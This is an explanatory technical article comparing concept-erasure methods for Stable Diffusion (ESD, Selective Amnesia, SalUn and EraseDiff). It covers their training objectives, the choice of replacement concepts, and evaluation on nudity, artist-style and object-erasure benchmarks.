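# Comparing concept-erasure methods for Stable Diffusion: ESD, Selective Amnesia, SalUn and EraseDiff

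## What it means to erase a concept from Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from written prompts. Its developers published the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) in 2022, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Concept erasure changes the weights of the trained model so that it stops generating a chosen thing, the target concept, but still generates everything else. The target might be nudity, a painter's style, a particular person or a class of objects such as churches. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) states the goal that a prompt naming the erased concept should never produce an image typical of it. The survey also counts as concept erasure methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation, but a user who has the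 weights can switch those off.

Four methods that change the model's weights appear repeatedly in published comparisons. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which needs only the concept's name and trains the model away from what it would normally generate for that name. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) adapts techniques from continual learning, the study of how networks learn new tasks without losing old ones, and lets the user choose what should appear in the concept's place. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) retrains only the weights most sensitive to the target concept. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) proposed EraseDiff, which treats erasure as a constraint on every training update while preserving the rest of the model.

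### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder, taken from the image-and-caption model CLIP, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the text embedding $c$. A U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through several resolutions and then expands it again, generates a representation of the image. A decoder converts that representation into pixels.

The U-Net works on a compressed version of the image rather than on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, observed that most bits in a digital image record detail that nobody notices, and that a generative model wastes computation on them. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a small array, the latent $z$, and a decoder that restores it. According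 to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, the encoder shrinks each side of the image eightfold and outputs four channels, so a 512-by-512 colour image of 786,432 numbers becomes a latent of 16,384.

Training repeats one exercise. Take the latent of a captioned image, pick a time step $t$ at random, and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, more of it the larger $t$ is, to get a noisy latent $z_t$. The U-Net receives $z_t$, the time step and the caption's embedding, and must output the noise. This output is the noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, and training minimises its average squared error:

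$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Generation reverses this process. It starts from pure noise $z_T$. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise and the sampler removes a portion of it, giving $z_{T-1}$ after the first step. This repeats, usually for 50 or 100 steps, and then the decoder turns the clean latent $z_0$ into a picture. The training loss has no term for Van Gogh or nudity, and what the model has learned about either shows up only in its noise predictions. All four erasure methods retrain the model to change those predictions.

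The prompt acts on the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which sit at several of its resolutions, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. Each layer computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the image features, the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text embedding, and $d$ is the length of a key vector. For each location in the image, the layer scores every word-piece of the prompt by how well its key matches the location's query, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. At a patch that will become a wheel, for example, most of the weight can go to the word "car".

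Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention, in which image locations exchange information with one another, contributed in both cases. An edit confined to cross-attention can therefore break the link between a word and a picture while leaving the model largely able to draw the thing. That may be enough for an artist's name, but it is less effective for nudity, which often appears when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

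The last piece is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised to make images follow their condition more closely. During training the caption is sometimes blank (in a tenth of cases for the later stages of version 1.4), so one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each generation step the sampler combines the two:

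$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c, t) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

When the guidance scale $\alpha$ is 0, the model ignores the prompt, and when it is 1, the model uses the ordinary prompted prediction. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that above 1, the model also moves away from the unprompted prediction. (Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule with a weight $w$, where $\alpha = 1 + w$.) Higher scales improve individual images but reduce variety.

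The bracketed difference is, in effect, what the prompt adds. Gandikota and colleagues amplified it tenfold, ran it through the decoder, and could see the styles and attributes of the named concept in the result. Guidance also magnifies the changes an erasure method makes, so small side effects of retraining can become large. At $\alpha = 7.5$, the scale they used for their test on everyday captions, a shift in the prompted prediction alone moves the combined prediction 7.5 times as far, and a shift in the unprompted prediction alone moves it 6.5 times as far in the opposite direction.

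### Why erase, when filters exist

Most papers test erasure on nudity. Gandikota and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which tend to produce unsuitable images, and a nudity detector flagged exposed body parts in 796 of the results. Heng and Soh worry more about real people, especially convincing fake nudes of celebrities.

Artists have a different complaint, that a prompt such as "art in the style of" followed by a name can produce a passable imitation of their work. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion in January 2023. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist plus one further image, and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that the same artist had made it. Genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the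 3.16 for genuine works by a similar human artist. The panel was small, but the imitations evidently resembled the artists' work. One of the five "artists" was a Japanese series, *Ajin: Demi-Human*, and the same copyright concern applies to fictional characters.

Wu and colleagues also cite a legal motive, the right under European and Californian law to demand the deletion of one's data. Deleting data is not quite the same as erasing a concept. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, use "machine unlearning" only for removing the influence of particular training examples, whereas concept erasure suppresses a concept the model may have learned from any number of images. The distinction is sound, though the methods do not fit neatly on either side of it. SalUn and EraseDiff, unlike ESD, come from the unlearning literature and use its vocabulary.

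The obvious alternative to erasure is a filter, and Stable Diffusion shipped with one. Its safety checker compares each finished image with a hidden list of unwanted concepts in CLIP's embedding space. This can work on a company's server, but users who run the model on their own computers can delete the few lines of code that make up the filter. A tutorial from August 2022 promised to show how in five seconds. Erasure is attractive because it changes the weights themselves, which leaves no separate component to remove. Some attacks can still circumvent it, and Kim and Qi devote a section of their survey to them. Gandikota and colleagues' claim that a user with the weights cannot circumvent erasure was therefore too strong.

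The other alternative is to clean the training data and retrain the model, as Stability AI, the company behind the release, did for version 2.0. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* describes training from scratch on a subset of LAION-5B, a collection of some five billion captioned web images, after an automatic classifier had screened out explicit material. On the I2P prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, a little over half the earlier model's count. Users also reported worse pictures, perhaps because the screening removed more than pornography.

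The usual estimate for retraining the model is 150,000 GPU-hours, which Gandikota and colleagues give for version 2.0 but took from the model card for version 1.4. Stability AI's version 2 card lists 200,000 hours, but under a heading that still reads "Stable Diffusion v1", so both numbers are uncertain. On the 256 GPUs that both cards list, retraining would take 24 to 33 days of continuous running. Heng and Soh point out that the developer would have to repeat it for every new concept. ESD takes 1,000 training steps with one example each.

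### What to forget, what to keep, what to draw instead

The unlearning literature splits the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, which holds the examples of the target concept, and retained data $D_r$, which hold everything else. This is easy when the data are labelled. To forget airplanes, for example, $D_f$ is the set of images labelled as airplanes. For Stable Diffusion, nobody has a list of the web images from which the model learned about nudity or Thomas Kinkade, and most people who want to edit the model don't have its training data.

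Researchers therefore generate substitute data. Wu and colleagues had the original model generate about 400 images from the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", and used those as the forget set. Heng and Soh also sample from the model before editing it, both for what it should forget and for what it should remember. ESD works from the concept's name and uses no collected image set. A forget set made from four prompts covers only the part of the concept that those prompts produce, and a small sample of retained data protects only what it contains.

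Stable Diffusion's U-Net outputs a noise prediction for any prompt, so the model still draws something when a prompt names an erased concept. Training therefore needs a replacement concept, which is what the model learns to draw instead. The replacement can be a related idea, an unrelated one or plain noise. To erase nudity, for example, Wu and colleagues used "a photo of pokemon".

### The model nobody can afford to train

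With a perfect forget set, the cleanest way to erase a concept would be to discard those examples and train a new model from scratch on the retained data. Fan and colleagues, like most of the unlearning field, treat this retrained model as the gold standard. Its output for the concept's prompt shows how a model behaves when it was never trained on the concept. It was still trained normally on everything else, so its other images show the quality an erasure method should preserve. The closer a method comes to the retrained model on both kinds of prompt, the better it is.

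A model can meet that standard and still classify the removed pictures correctly. Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and retrained an image classifier on the rest. The new classifier still labelled almost 95% of the removed pictures correctly, because it had learned what cats and trucks look like from the remaining ones. A method that made the classifier fail on all the removed pictures would have erased far more than retraining did. By contrast, a small image generator retrained without the whole airplane class drew something unrelated when asked for an airplane, while its other classes stayed intact.

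Retraining the CIFAR-10 classifier took 43 minutes, but retraining Stable Diffusion would take so much compute that Fan and colleagues left the retrained model out of their comparison. The EraseDiff tests don't include one either. Version 2.0 is the closest existing model to a Stable Diffusion retrained without nudity, but it is a poor reference because it has a different text encoder and a different selection of training images, and its filter let a lot of nudity through. Researchers therefore use two substitutes. They compare the erased model's output on harmless prompts with the original model's output or real photographs, and they check how often the target concept still appears, with zero as the goal.

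### Four questions, three test sets

Without the reference, the evaluation of an erased model comes down to four separate questions.

The standard measure of image quality after erasure is FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, where lower means closer. The CLIP score measures how similar an image is to its prompt according to the CLIP model, and higher is better. Neither measures whether the edited model still draws what the original would have drawn, because a different dog in a different park may score equally well on both. To check this, one can start both models from the same noise and prompt and compare the two images. Any of the erased concept that still appears is called residual generation, which researchers count with a detector or a classifier.

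Erasure has to be judged on both whether the concept is gone and whether the model still produces good images, because a method can succeed at one and fail at the other. Wu and colleagues tried two older unlearning techniques to make a small CIFAR-10 generator forget airplanes. Further training on the other nine classes kept image quality high, with an FID of 8.21 compared with 9.63 for the original model (lower is better), but a classifier still put the probability of an airplane at 0.96. Reversing the training on airplanes lowered that probability to 0.61 but ruined the images, raising the FID to 76.73.

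To test whether nudity has been erased, researchers generate images from I2P prompts and count exposed body parts with a detector called NudeNet. Many I2P prompts never mention nudity, so they test whether the model produces it unprompted as well as on request. Gandikota and colleagues found that NudeNet reports male genitalia too often, and checked those cases by hand. For harmless requests, researchers use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, typically 30,000 at a time. COCO contains almost no nudity, so it shows whether the model can still draw a kitchen or a bus after erasure. It is much less informative about swimmers or classical sculpture, where erasing nudity seems more likely to cause damage.

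Imagenette is used to test object erasure. It is a set of ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection, including tench (a fish), church, French horn and parachute. The tester erases one class, prompts the model with "an image of a" and each class name, and runs the results through an ImageNet classifier. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from target prompts that the classifier does not recognise as the target. Retain accuracy is the share from the other prompts that it still recognises correctly. UA can be high even before erasure. When Gandikota and colleagues tested the original model this way, the classifier recognised 99.6% of its French horns but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so an unedited Stable Diffusion already has a UA of 84.4% for cassette players.

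## What each method trains the model to draw instead

The four methods differ in how they set the new noise prediction for the target concept. ESD calculates it from the original model's predictions, without anyone choosing what the model will draw instead. The other three take it from a replacement concept that the user picks.

### ESD trains the model away from the concept

Gandikota and colleagues start with probabilities. The original model, with weights $\theta^*$, gives each image $x$ a probability $P_{\theta^*}(x)$. It also implies a probability $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ that the concept $c$ describes $x$. They want a new model that produces an image less often the better $c$ describes it:

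$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Take two images that the original model draws equally often, where $c$ describes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.01. The new model should draw the second image 90 times as often as the first at $\eta = 1$, and 729,000 times as often at $\eta = 3$.

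Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole image, but generation doesn't need them. It needs only the score, the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction in which to change an image to make it more probable. Bayes' rule turns $P(c|x)$ into $P(x|c)P(c)/P(x)$. After taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $x$, the term $P(c)$ drops out because it is the same for every image, which leaves

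$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big(\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x|c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big)$$

Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, connects the score of a noisy image with the noise in it. At a given time step the two differ only by a constant factor, so each score can give way to a noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

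The right-hand side is the classifier-free guidance rule with a negative scale, $\alpha = -\eta$. Ordinary guidance amplifies what the prompt adds to the picture, whereas ESD subtracts it and trains the model to produce the result as its normal output for the prompt.

Suppose that at one position in the latent, the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", so the prompt adds 0.3. At $\eta = 0$ the target would be 0.2, and the model would learn to treat "nudity" like an empty prompt. Any positive $\eta$ moves the target below 0.2, in the direction opposite to the prompt's effect. The target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$ at $\eta = 1$ and $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$ at $\eta = 3$.

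Guidance amplifies the change again when the user generates an image. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's combined prediction is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. If the edited model has learned the $\eta = 1$ target perfectly and its unprompted prediction is still 0.2, the combined prediction is $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.3) = -2.05$. Real training won't hit the target exactly, but this amplification may explain why a modest $\eta$ can be enough.

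The first formula in ESD's derivation makes the concept rarer in everything the model draws, but the training rule changes only the prediction for the prompt $c$. A model that changed only as the rule requires would avoid nudity for the prompt "nudity" but draw it as often as before for other prompts that tend to produce it. ESD therefore depends on the change also affecting other prompts. Gandikota and colleagues encourage this for nudity with a variant called ESD-u, which trains only the layers outside cross-attention.

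The training loop needs two copies of the model, one of them frozen. At each step:

1. The edited copy receives the prompt $c$ and generates an image partway, which gives a noisy latent $z_t$.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with the prompt and once without.
3. The rule above combines the two predictions into a target.
4. One gradient step moves the edited copy's own prediction for $z_t$ and $c$ closer to that target, measured by squared error.

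ESD's training loop needs no stored images, because the model being trained generates the partly denoised latents. These latents change as the model's output for "nudity" changes.

To test how much a larger $\eta$ degrades images of unrelated concepts, Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three strengths. They then generated 1,000 images of each of the ten Imagenette classes, none of which is related to nudity, and measured how often a 1,000-label classifier recognised them.

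| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 10 roughly halves the remaining nudity, from 17% to 8% of cases, but makes the damage to images of golf balls and garbage trucks almost five times as large. For most purposes the added damage outweighs the reduction in nudity, and Gandikota and colleagues use $\eta = 1$ for their main nudity and art experiments.

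Apart from strength, ESD is limited because it can only subtract what the prompt adds. When ESD erased whole object classes, it sometimes removed only the most distinctive parts, such as the crosses on churches and the ribs of parachutes. This is probably because the two predictions differ most where the concept stands out from an average picture, and a plain wall or a stretch of fabric doesn't stand out much.

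### Selective Amnesia trains on false captions

Heng and Soh first tried the most direct approach, which is to lower the probability that the model gives to images of the target. In their notation, $x_f$ and $c_f$ are the images and prompts to forget, and training should maximise

$$-\log p(x_f|\theta, c_f) - \lambda \sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where the second term, the Fisher penalty, holds the weights that matter most near their old values. The trouble is in the first term. Nobody can calculate $\log p(x_f|\theta, c_f)$ for a diffusion model. Training works instead with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that one can calculate and that never exceeds the log-likelihood. For a diffusion model it amounts, up to sign and weighting, to the familiar error in the noise prediction.

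A lower bound is useful for increasing a likelihood, since the likelihood can never be below it, but nearly useless for decreasing the likelihood. If the log-likelihood is −100 and the bound is −110, an optimiser can drive the bound down to −500 while the log-likelihood stays at −100, and the model will have forgotten nothing. There are also countless ways to make a noise prediction worse, and the objective doesn't favour the harmless ones.

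Heng and Soh showed the failure on a variational autoencoder, a small image generator that also trains on an ELBO. They took a model trained to draw handwritten digits and lowered the bound for the digit 0. The model still drew zeros, and its other digits got much worse, even though training included samples of them to preserve them.

Their solution replaces the minimisation with a maximisation. They choose a surrogate distribution $q(x|c_f)$, a set of images that differs from the true images of the target $p(x|c_f)$, and train the model to make *those* images likely when the prompt names the target:

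$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{q(x|c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x|\theta, c)\big]$$

where $p_f(c)$ is the distribution of the prompts to forget. The lower bound now works in the right direction, because training raises it.

To erase Brad Pitt from Stable Diffusion, Selective Amnesia used the original model to generate 1,000 images from the prompt "a middle aged man", captioned them all "Brad Pitt", and trained on them with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. These images are the surrogate distribution, which represents the replacement concept.

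Two results are meant to show that this lowers the likelihood of the target. Theorem 1 assumes that the original weights $\theta^*$ reproduce the training distribution perfectly. If $\theta^q$ are the weights that best fit the surrogate images, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x|\theta^q, c)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x|\theta^*, c)\big]$$

The retrained model gives real images of the target an average log-likelihood no higher than the original model did. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another and is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The retrained model's average log-likelihood minus the original's equals the original model's divergence from the true images minus the retrained model's. The first divergence is zero by assumption and the second can't be negative,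 so the difference can't be positive.

This is less impressive than it looks. If the original model fits perfectly, then *every* other set of weights fits equally well or worse, including weights that had nothing to do with the surrogate. The useful result is Corollary 1, which adds the assumption that the retrained model reproduces the surrogate exactly, and gives the size of the drop:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)\,p_f(c)}\big[\log p(x|\theta^q, c) - \log p(x|\theta^*, c)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{p_f(c)}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(x|c)\,\|\,q(x|c)\big)\big]$$

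The further the surrogate is from the target, the more the model forgets. For example, if the prompt "Brad Pitt" has only two possible outcomes, a picture of Pitt with probability 0.9 and a picture of another man with probability 0.1, then a surrogate that reverses these probabilities lowers the average log-likelihood of the true images from −0.325 to −2.083. The difference, 1.758, is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

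Neither assumption holds for Stable Diffusion, because the original model isn't a perfect fit and the Fisher penalty stops the retrained model from fitting the surrogate exactly. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect forgetting but doesn't guarantee how much.

Taken on its own, the corollary favours the surrogate least like the concept being erased. For their smaller models, Heng and Soh chose such a surrogate, images in which every pixel has a uniformly random value. On images that the digit model drew for "0", a classifier's average probability for that digit fell from 96.7% to 5.8%.

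For Stable Diffusion, Heng and Soh chose surrogates that would be useful to the user over ones as far as possible from the erased concept, since someone who types "Brad Pitt in a tuxedo" presumably prefers a stranger in a tuxedo to random pixels. By the corollary's measure, training the model to draw a middle-aged man makes it forget Brad Pitt less than training it to draw random pixels would. They replaced Pitt with "a middle aged man" and Angelina Jolie with "a middle aged woman", then replaced both actors with clowns in a second run to show how much control the user has. They replaced Van Gogh's style with pop art. For nudity, they used "a person wearing clothes" and paired those images at random with the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual" during training. They list having to choose the surrogate by hand as a limitation of their method.

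### SalUn and EraseDiff borrow another prompt's prediction

SalUn's forgetting loss comes from image classification, where random labelling is an old unlearning technique. To make a classifier forget some pictures of cats, one gives them wrong labels, such as "truck" or "frog", and trains a little longer. Fan and colleagues carried the idea over to image generation with this loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\big\|_2^2\Big] + \beta\,\ell_{\mathrm{MSE}}(\theta; D_r)$$

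Here $z_t$ is a noisy latent of an image from the forget set, $c$ is the target prompt and $c'$ is any other prompt. The first term shrinks as the model's predictions for $z_t$ under $c$ and $c'$ get closer. The second is the ordinary training loss on the retained data, multiplied by $\beta$, which is set to 0.5 for Stable Diffusion. SalUn also applies a weight mask, so only part of the network changes.

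The word "random" describes SalUn's replacements better for the classifier than for Stable Diffusion. To erase nudity, Fan and colleagues generated 800 images from "a photo of a nude person" as the forget set and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes" as the retained data. They also used the second prompt as the replacement, so they chose it as deliberately as Heng and Soh chose theirs.

The paper's descriptions of this step don't entirely agree. The text pairs the target prompt with an image that doesn't belong to it, as Selective Amnesia does. The pseudocode pairs the target's images with a different prompt, and the formula runs one latent through the model under both prompts. The difference matters because training on photographs of nudes captioned "a person wearing clothes" with the ordinary loss would teach the model to draw nudes when prompted for clothed people. The formula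 avoids this because it compares two predictions instead of training the model to reconstruct the nude.

EraseDiff has nearly the same forgetting loss. Wu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon_f - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\big\|_2^2\Big], \qquad \epsilon_f = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_m, t)$$

with $c_m$ as the replacement prompt. The novelty of EraseDiff lies in how it combines this loss with the retained data, through a constrained gradient. When the target is an object class, the replacement is simply another class, and for nudity it is the pokemon prompt.

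In the example with single numbers, suppose the model predicts 0.3 for the same latent when prompted for a clothed person. SalUn would then move the prediction for "nudity" from 0.5 to 0.3. ESD at $\eta = 1$ would move it to −0.1, three times as far. The model already predicts 0.3 for a sensible prompt, but −0.1 may not correspond to any picture.

SalUn and EraseDiff both take the replacement's prediction from the model being trained, whereas ESD takes it from a frozen copy. Their loss is therefore zero whenever the model makes the same prediction for both prompts, even if it draws nudes for both. SalUn's retained data counter this by training the model to keep drawing the replacement, because they are the images that the replacement prompt produced. EraseDiff's retained data for nudity were about 400 images of people wearing clothes and did not include the replacement, pokemon. An implementation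 can solve the problem by blocking gradients through the replacement's prediction, though neither formula includes that step.

Wu and colleagues also tested two other targets for EraseDiff on a small CIFAR-10 generator that had to forget airplanes. One version used the prediction for another class, and the second used numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. In the second version, the random numbers replace the noise that the model should predict. Because they are unrelated to the image, the model minimizes its squared error by predicting their average, 0.5, everywhere. Wu and colleagues present this version as following Selective Amnesia, but it differs from that method, in which Heng and Soh taught their model to draw random pixels.

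The model forgot airplanes about equally well whether the target was another class or random numbers. A classifier gave "airplane" an average probability of 0.24 with the other class and 0.22 with random numbers. Random numbers gave better image quality for the remaining nine classes (an FID of 7.61 against 8.66), but less varied images. A meaningless target therefore does little harm in a generator with ten labels, but Stable Diffusion takes free text, and its concepts overlap much more.

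### Pushing away and remapping

The table sets out what each method trains on when it erases nudity.

| Method | Source of the noisy latent | What the prediction for the target prompt should match | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | The edited model's own half-finished image | The original model's unprompted prediction, minus $\eta$ times what the prompt adds | None |
| Selective Amnesia | A picture of the replacement | The noise added to that picture | "a person wearing clothes" |
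| SalUn | A picture of the target | The prediction for the replacement prompt | "a photo of a person wearing clothes" |
| EraseDiff | A picture of the target | The prediction for the replacement prompt | "a photo of pokemon" |

ESD pushes the model away from a concept and needs only the concept's name. This helps when someone has hundreds of artists to remove and no preference about what replaces them. However, ESD doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. After erasing Brad Pitt, a prompt with his name could produce another man, a landscape or a face with missing features. Heng and Soh call this training process uncontrollable and found that it sometimes produced images with no face or no relation to the prompt.

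The three remapping methods are meant to let the user choose what the model draws instead. However, Corollary 1 implies a drawback to choosing a replacement close to the target, and a replacement that shares most of the target's features leaves most of those features in the picture. Heng and Soh found that ESD removed more nudity than their own method, Selective Amnesia. They suggest that ESD benefits from using the way Stable Diffusion combines its predictions, and they leave combining ESD's thoroughness with their method's control to future work.

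The source of the latents may also matter, but none of the four papers isolates its effect. Selective Amnesia trains on noisy pictures of clothed people, which are the states the model passes through when the remapping succeeds. SalUn and EraseDiff train on noisy pictures of nudes, so the model learns how to respond once a nude has begun to form. That might help more with prompts that produce nudity without mentioning it, but this is a guess. Comparing the scores of SalUn and Selective Amnesia can't confirm it, because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

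*TEA* (2026) describes a third approach, which edits the representation of the prompt. Safe prompts help train a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell them from prompts for the target. The edit then has to move the target's representation across the classifier's boundary, but the representation can end up anywhere on the safe side and isn't mapped onto a safe prompt.

The erasure still worked when the researchers removed every mention of dresses, robes and swimwear from the safe prompts, which they did to check that the wording wasn't acting as a hidden replacement. For example, "Naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach".

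### Which replacement does the least damage

For users who must choose a replacement, the best evidence comes from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025). It observes that most earlier methods replace every unwanted concept with the same target, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt, and examines how this affects related concepts.

The test uses 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has a central concept and four relatives, chosen based on which concepts a classifier confuses. For example, of 500 images that Stable Diffusion drew for "English springer", 315 had "Clumber spaniel" among the classifier's top ten guesses. Damage is measured by generating 500 images of each concept before and after an erasure and comparing how often the correct label is among the classifier's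 top five guesses.

Each concept was first erased by mapping it to an empty prompt. This mostly damaged similar concepts. Removing the English springer made the model much worse at drawing other dogs but left vehicles and buildings almost unaffected. Erasing concept A could also harm B more than erasing B harmed A. The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model already had trouble drawing both. Removing nudity, guns, Van Gogh or Taylor Swift had little effect on the 25 concepts apart from these two.

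Next they erased the central concept of each group seven times, each time with a different replacement.

| Replacement | Example for "English springer" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "springer spaniel" | Least damage, but the weakest erasure |
| Close relative (two tried) | "Clumber spaniel" | Best preservation among replacements that still erased the target |
| Parent category | "dog" | Related concepts still suffered, and some erasures were slightly weaker |
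| Unrelated concept (two tried) | A concept from outside the group | About as much damage as the empty prompt |
| Empty prompt | "" | Clear damage to close relatives |

The pattern held in all five groups, and Bui and colleagues report consistent results on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They explain that turning one spaniel into another takes a smaller change to the weights than turning a spaniel into nothing in particular, so it affects other concepts less. The result for parent categories is surprising, because most people would probably pick "dog" as the replacement.

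With $\eta = 0$, ESD would map the concept to an empty prompt, which was already among the more damaging choices. A positive $\eta$ moves the prediction even further from the original. This would help explain why ESD-u damages unrelated objects more as $\eta$ rises, although the seven-way comparison didn't test ESD's own objective.

Bui and colleagues then built Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for the replacement during training. Before each update, it adjusts a weighted mixture of the 100 vocabulary entries closest to the target to make two quantities large. The first is the distance between the edited model's prediction for the target and the original model's prediction for the mixture, which rules out synonyms. The second is how much the edit has changed the model's prediction for the mixture, which selects close relatives of the target because erasure disturbs them most.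 The weight update then reduces both quantities.

One experiment compared AGE with ESD by erasing five Imagenette classes at once and keeping the other five. The kept classes appeared among the classifier's top five guesses for 95.6% of images with AGE and 56.1% with ESD, compared with 97.6% for the original model. AGE also erased more thoroughly, with the unwanted class absent from the top five in 95.7% of images, against 88.9% for ESD. The choice of replacement doesn't explain all of the improvement, because AGE's loss also contains a term that explicitly protects the replacement mixture, and ESD's does not.

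Other researchers agree that the choice of replacement matters but disagree about how to make it. In controlled tests, *SELECT* (2025) found that the type of replacement affected both how well the target was erased and how much neighbouring concepts were degraded. Concepts whose effects are spread more widely through the model were more sensitive to the choice, so no fixed replacement suited every concept. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), which deals with a newer family of image generators, still uses a fixed rule. The replacement is the target's immediate parent category, as named by a language model, or a clearly different member of the same category if no good parent exists. This is nearly the opposite of what Bui and colleagues would recommend, but the rule is easy to apply to any object, and their finding rests on only five central concepts, all physical things.

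Nudity is harder to fit into the pattern. When Wu and colleagues tried two replacements for it in EraseDiff, "a person wearing clothes" did more damage than a pokemon. It ought to have done less, because it looks like a close relative of nudity that isn't a synonym. On 30,000 COCO captions, the pokemon version had an FID of 17.01 and a CLIP score of 30.58, while the clothed version was worse on both, at 19.55 and 30.31. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

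One possibility is that COCO has many clothed people and few cartoon creatures, so the test would pick up any disturbance around the clothed replacement but miss one around the pokemon. Another is that a pokemon is closer to the right kind of replacement than it seems. When AGE searched for a replacement for nudity, it passed through concepts including "Model", "Drawing" and "Toy". A single comparison can't separate these explanations, and neither FID nor the CLIP score on everyday captions would reveal damage to, say, pictures of swimmers.

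Wu and colleagues call the choice of replacement flexible and not the main concern of their work, but it affects how their results compare with SalUn's. SalUn's FID in their test was 25.06. EraseDiff's was 8.05 points lower when the replacement was a pokemon and 5.51 points lower when it was a clothed person, which Fan and colleagues had used for SalUn. Nearly a third of EraseDiff's apparent 8.05-point advantage in image quality may therefore come from the choice of replacement.

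## How each method protects the rest of the model

A forgetting loss covers only the target concept, but it changes weights that the model also uses to generate everything else. A training step that alters the prediction for "nudity" also slightly alters the predictions for "a man reading on a beach" and "a bowl of soup". The four methods limit this side effect in different ways. ESD trains only some of the layers. Selective Amnesia penalises changes to important weights and keeps training the model on images it generated before the erasure. SalUn freezes half the weights, and EraseDiff corrects the direction of every update.

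### ESD relies on the choice of layers

Gandikota and colleagues include no term in ESD's loss to preserve other images. The only protection comes from keeping training short and choosing which layers to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the U-Net, and ESD-u trains all the other layers. A number at the end of the name gives the strength $\eta$, so ESD-u-3 is ESD-u with $\eta = 3$.

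ESD-x suits concepts that people ask for by name. Each cross-attention layer multiplies the prompt's word vectors by learned matrices to get its keys and values. Training can adjust those matrices to change the result for the "Van Gogh" vectors. A prompt without his name supplies different vectors, so it should be affected much less. Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also weakened other artists' styles, while ESD-x left them nearly intact.

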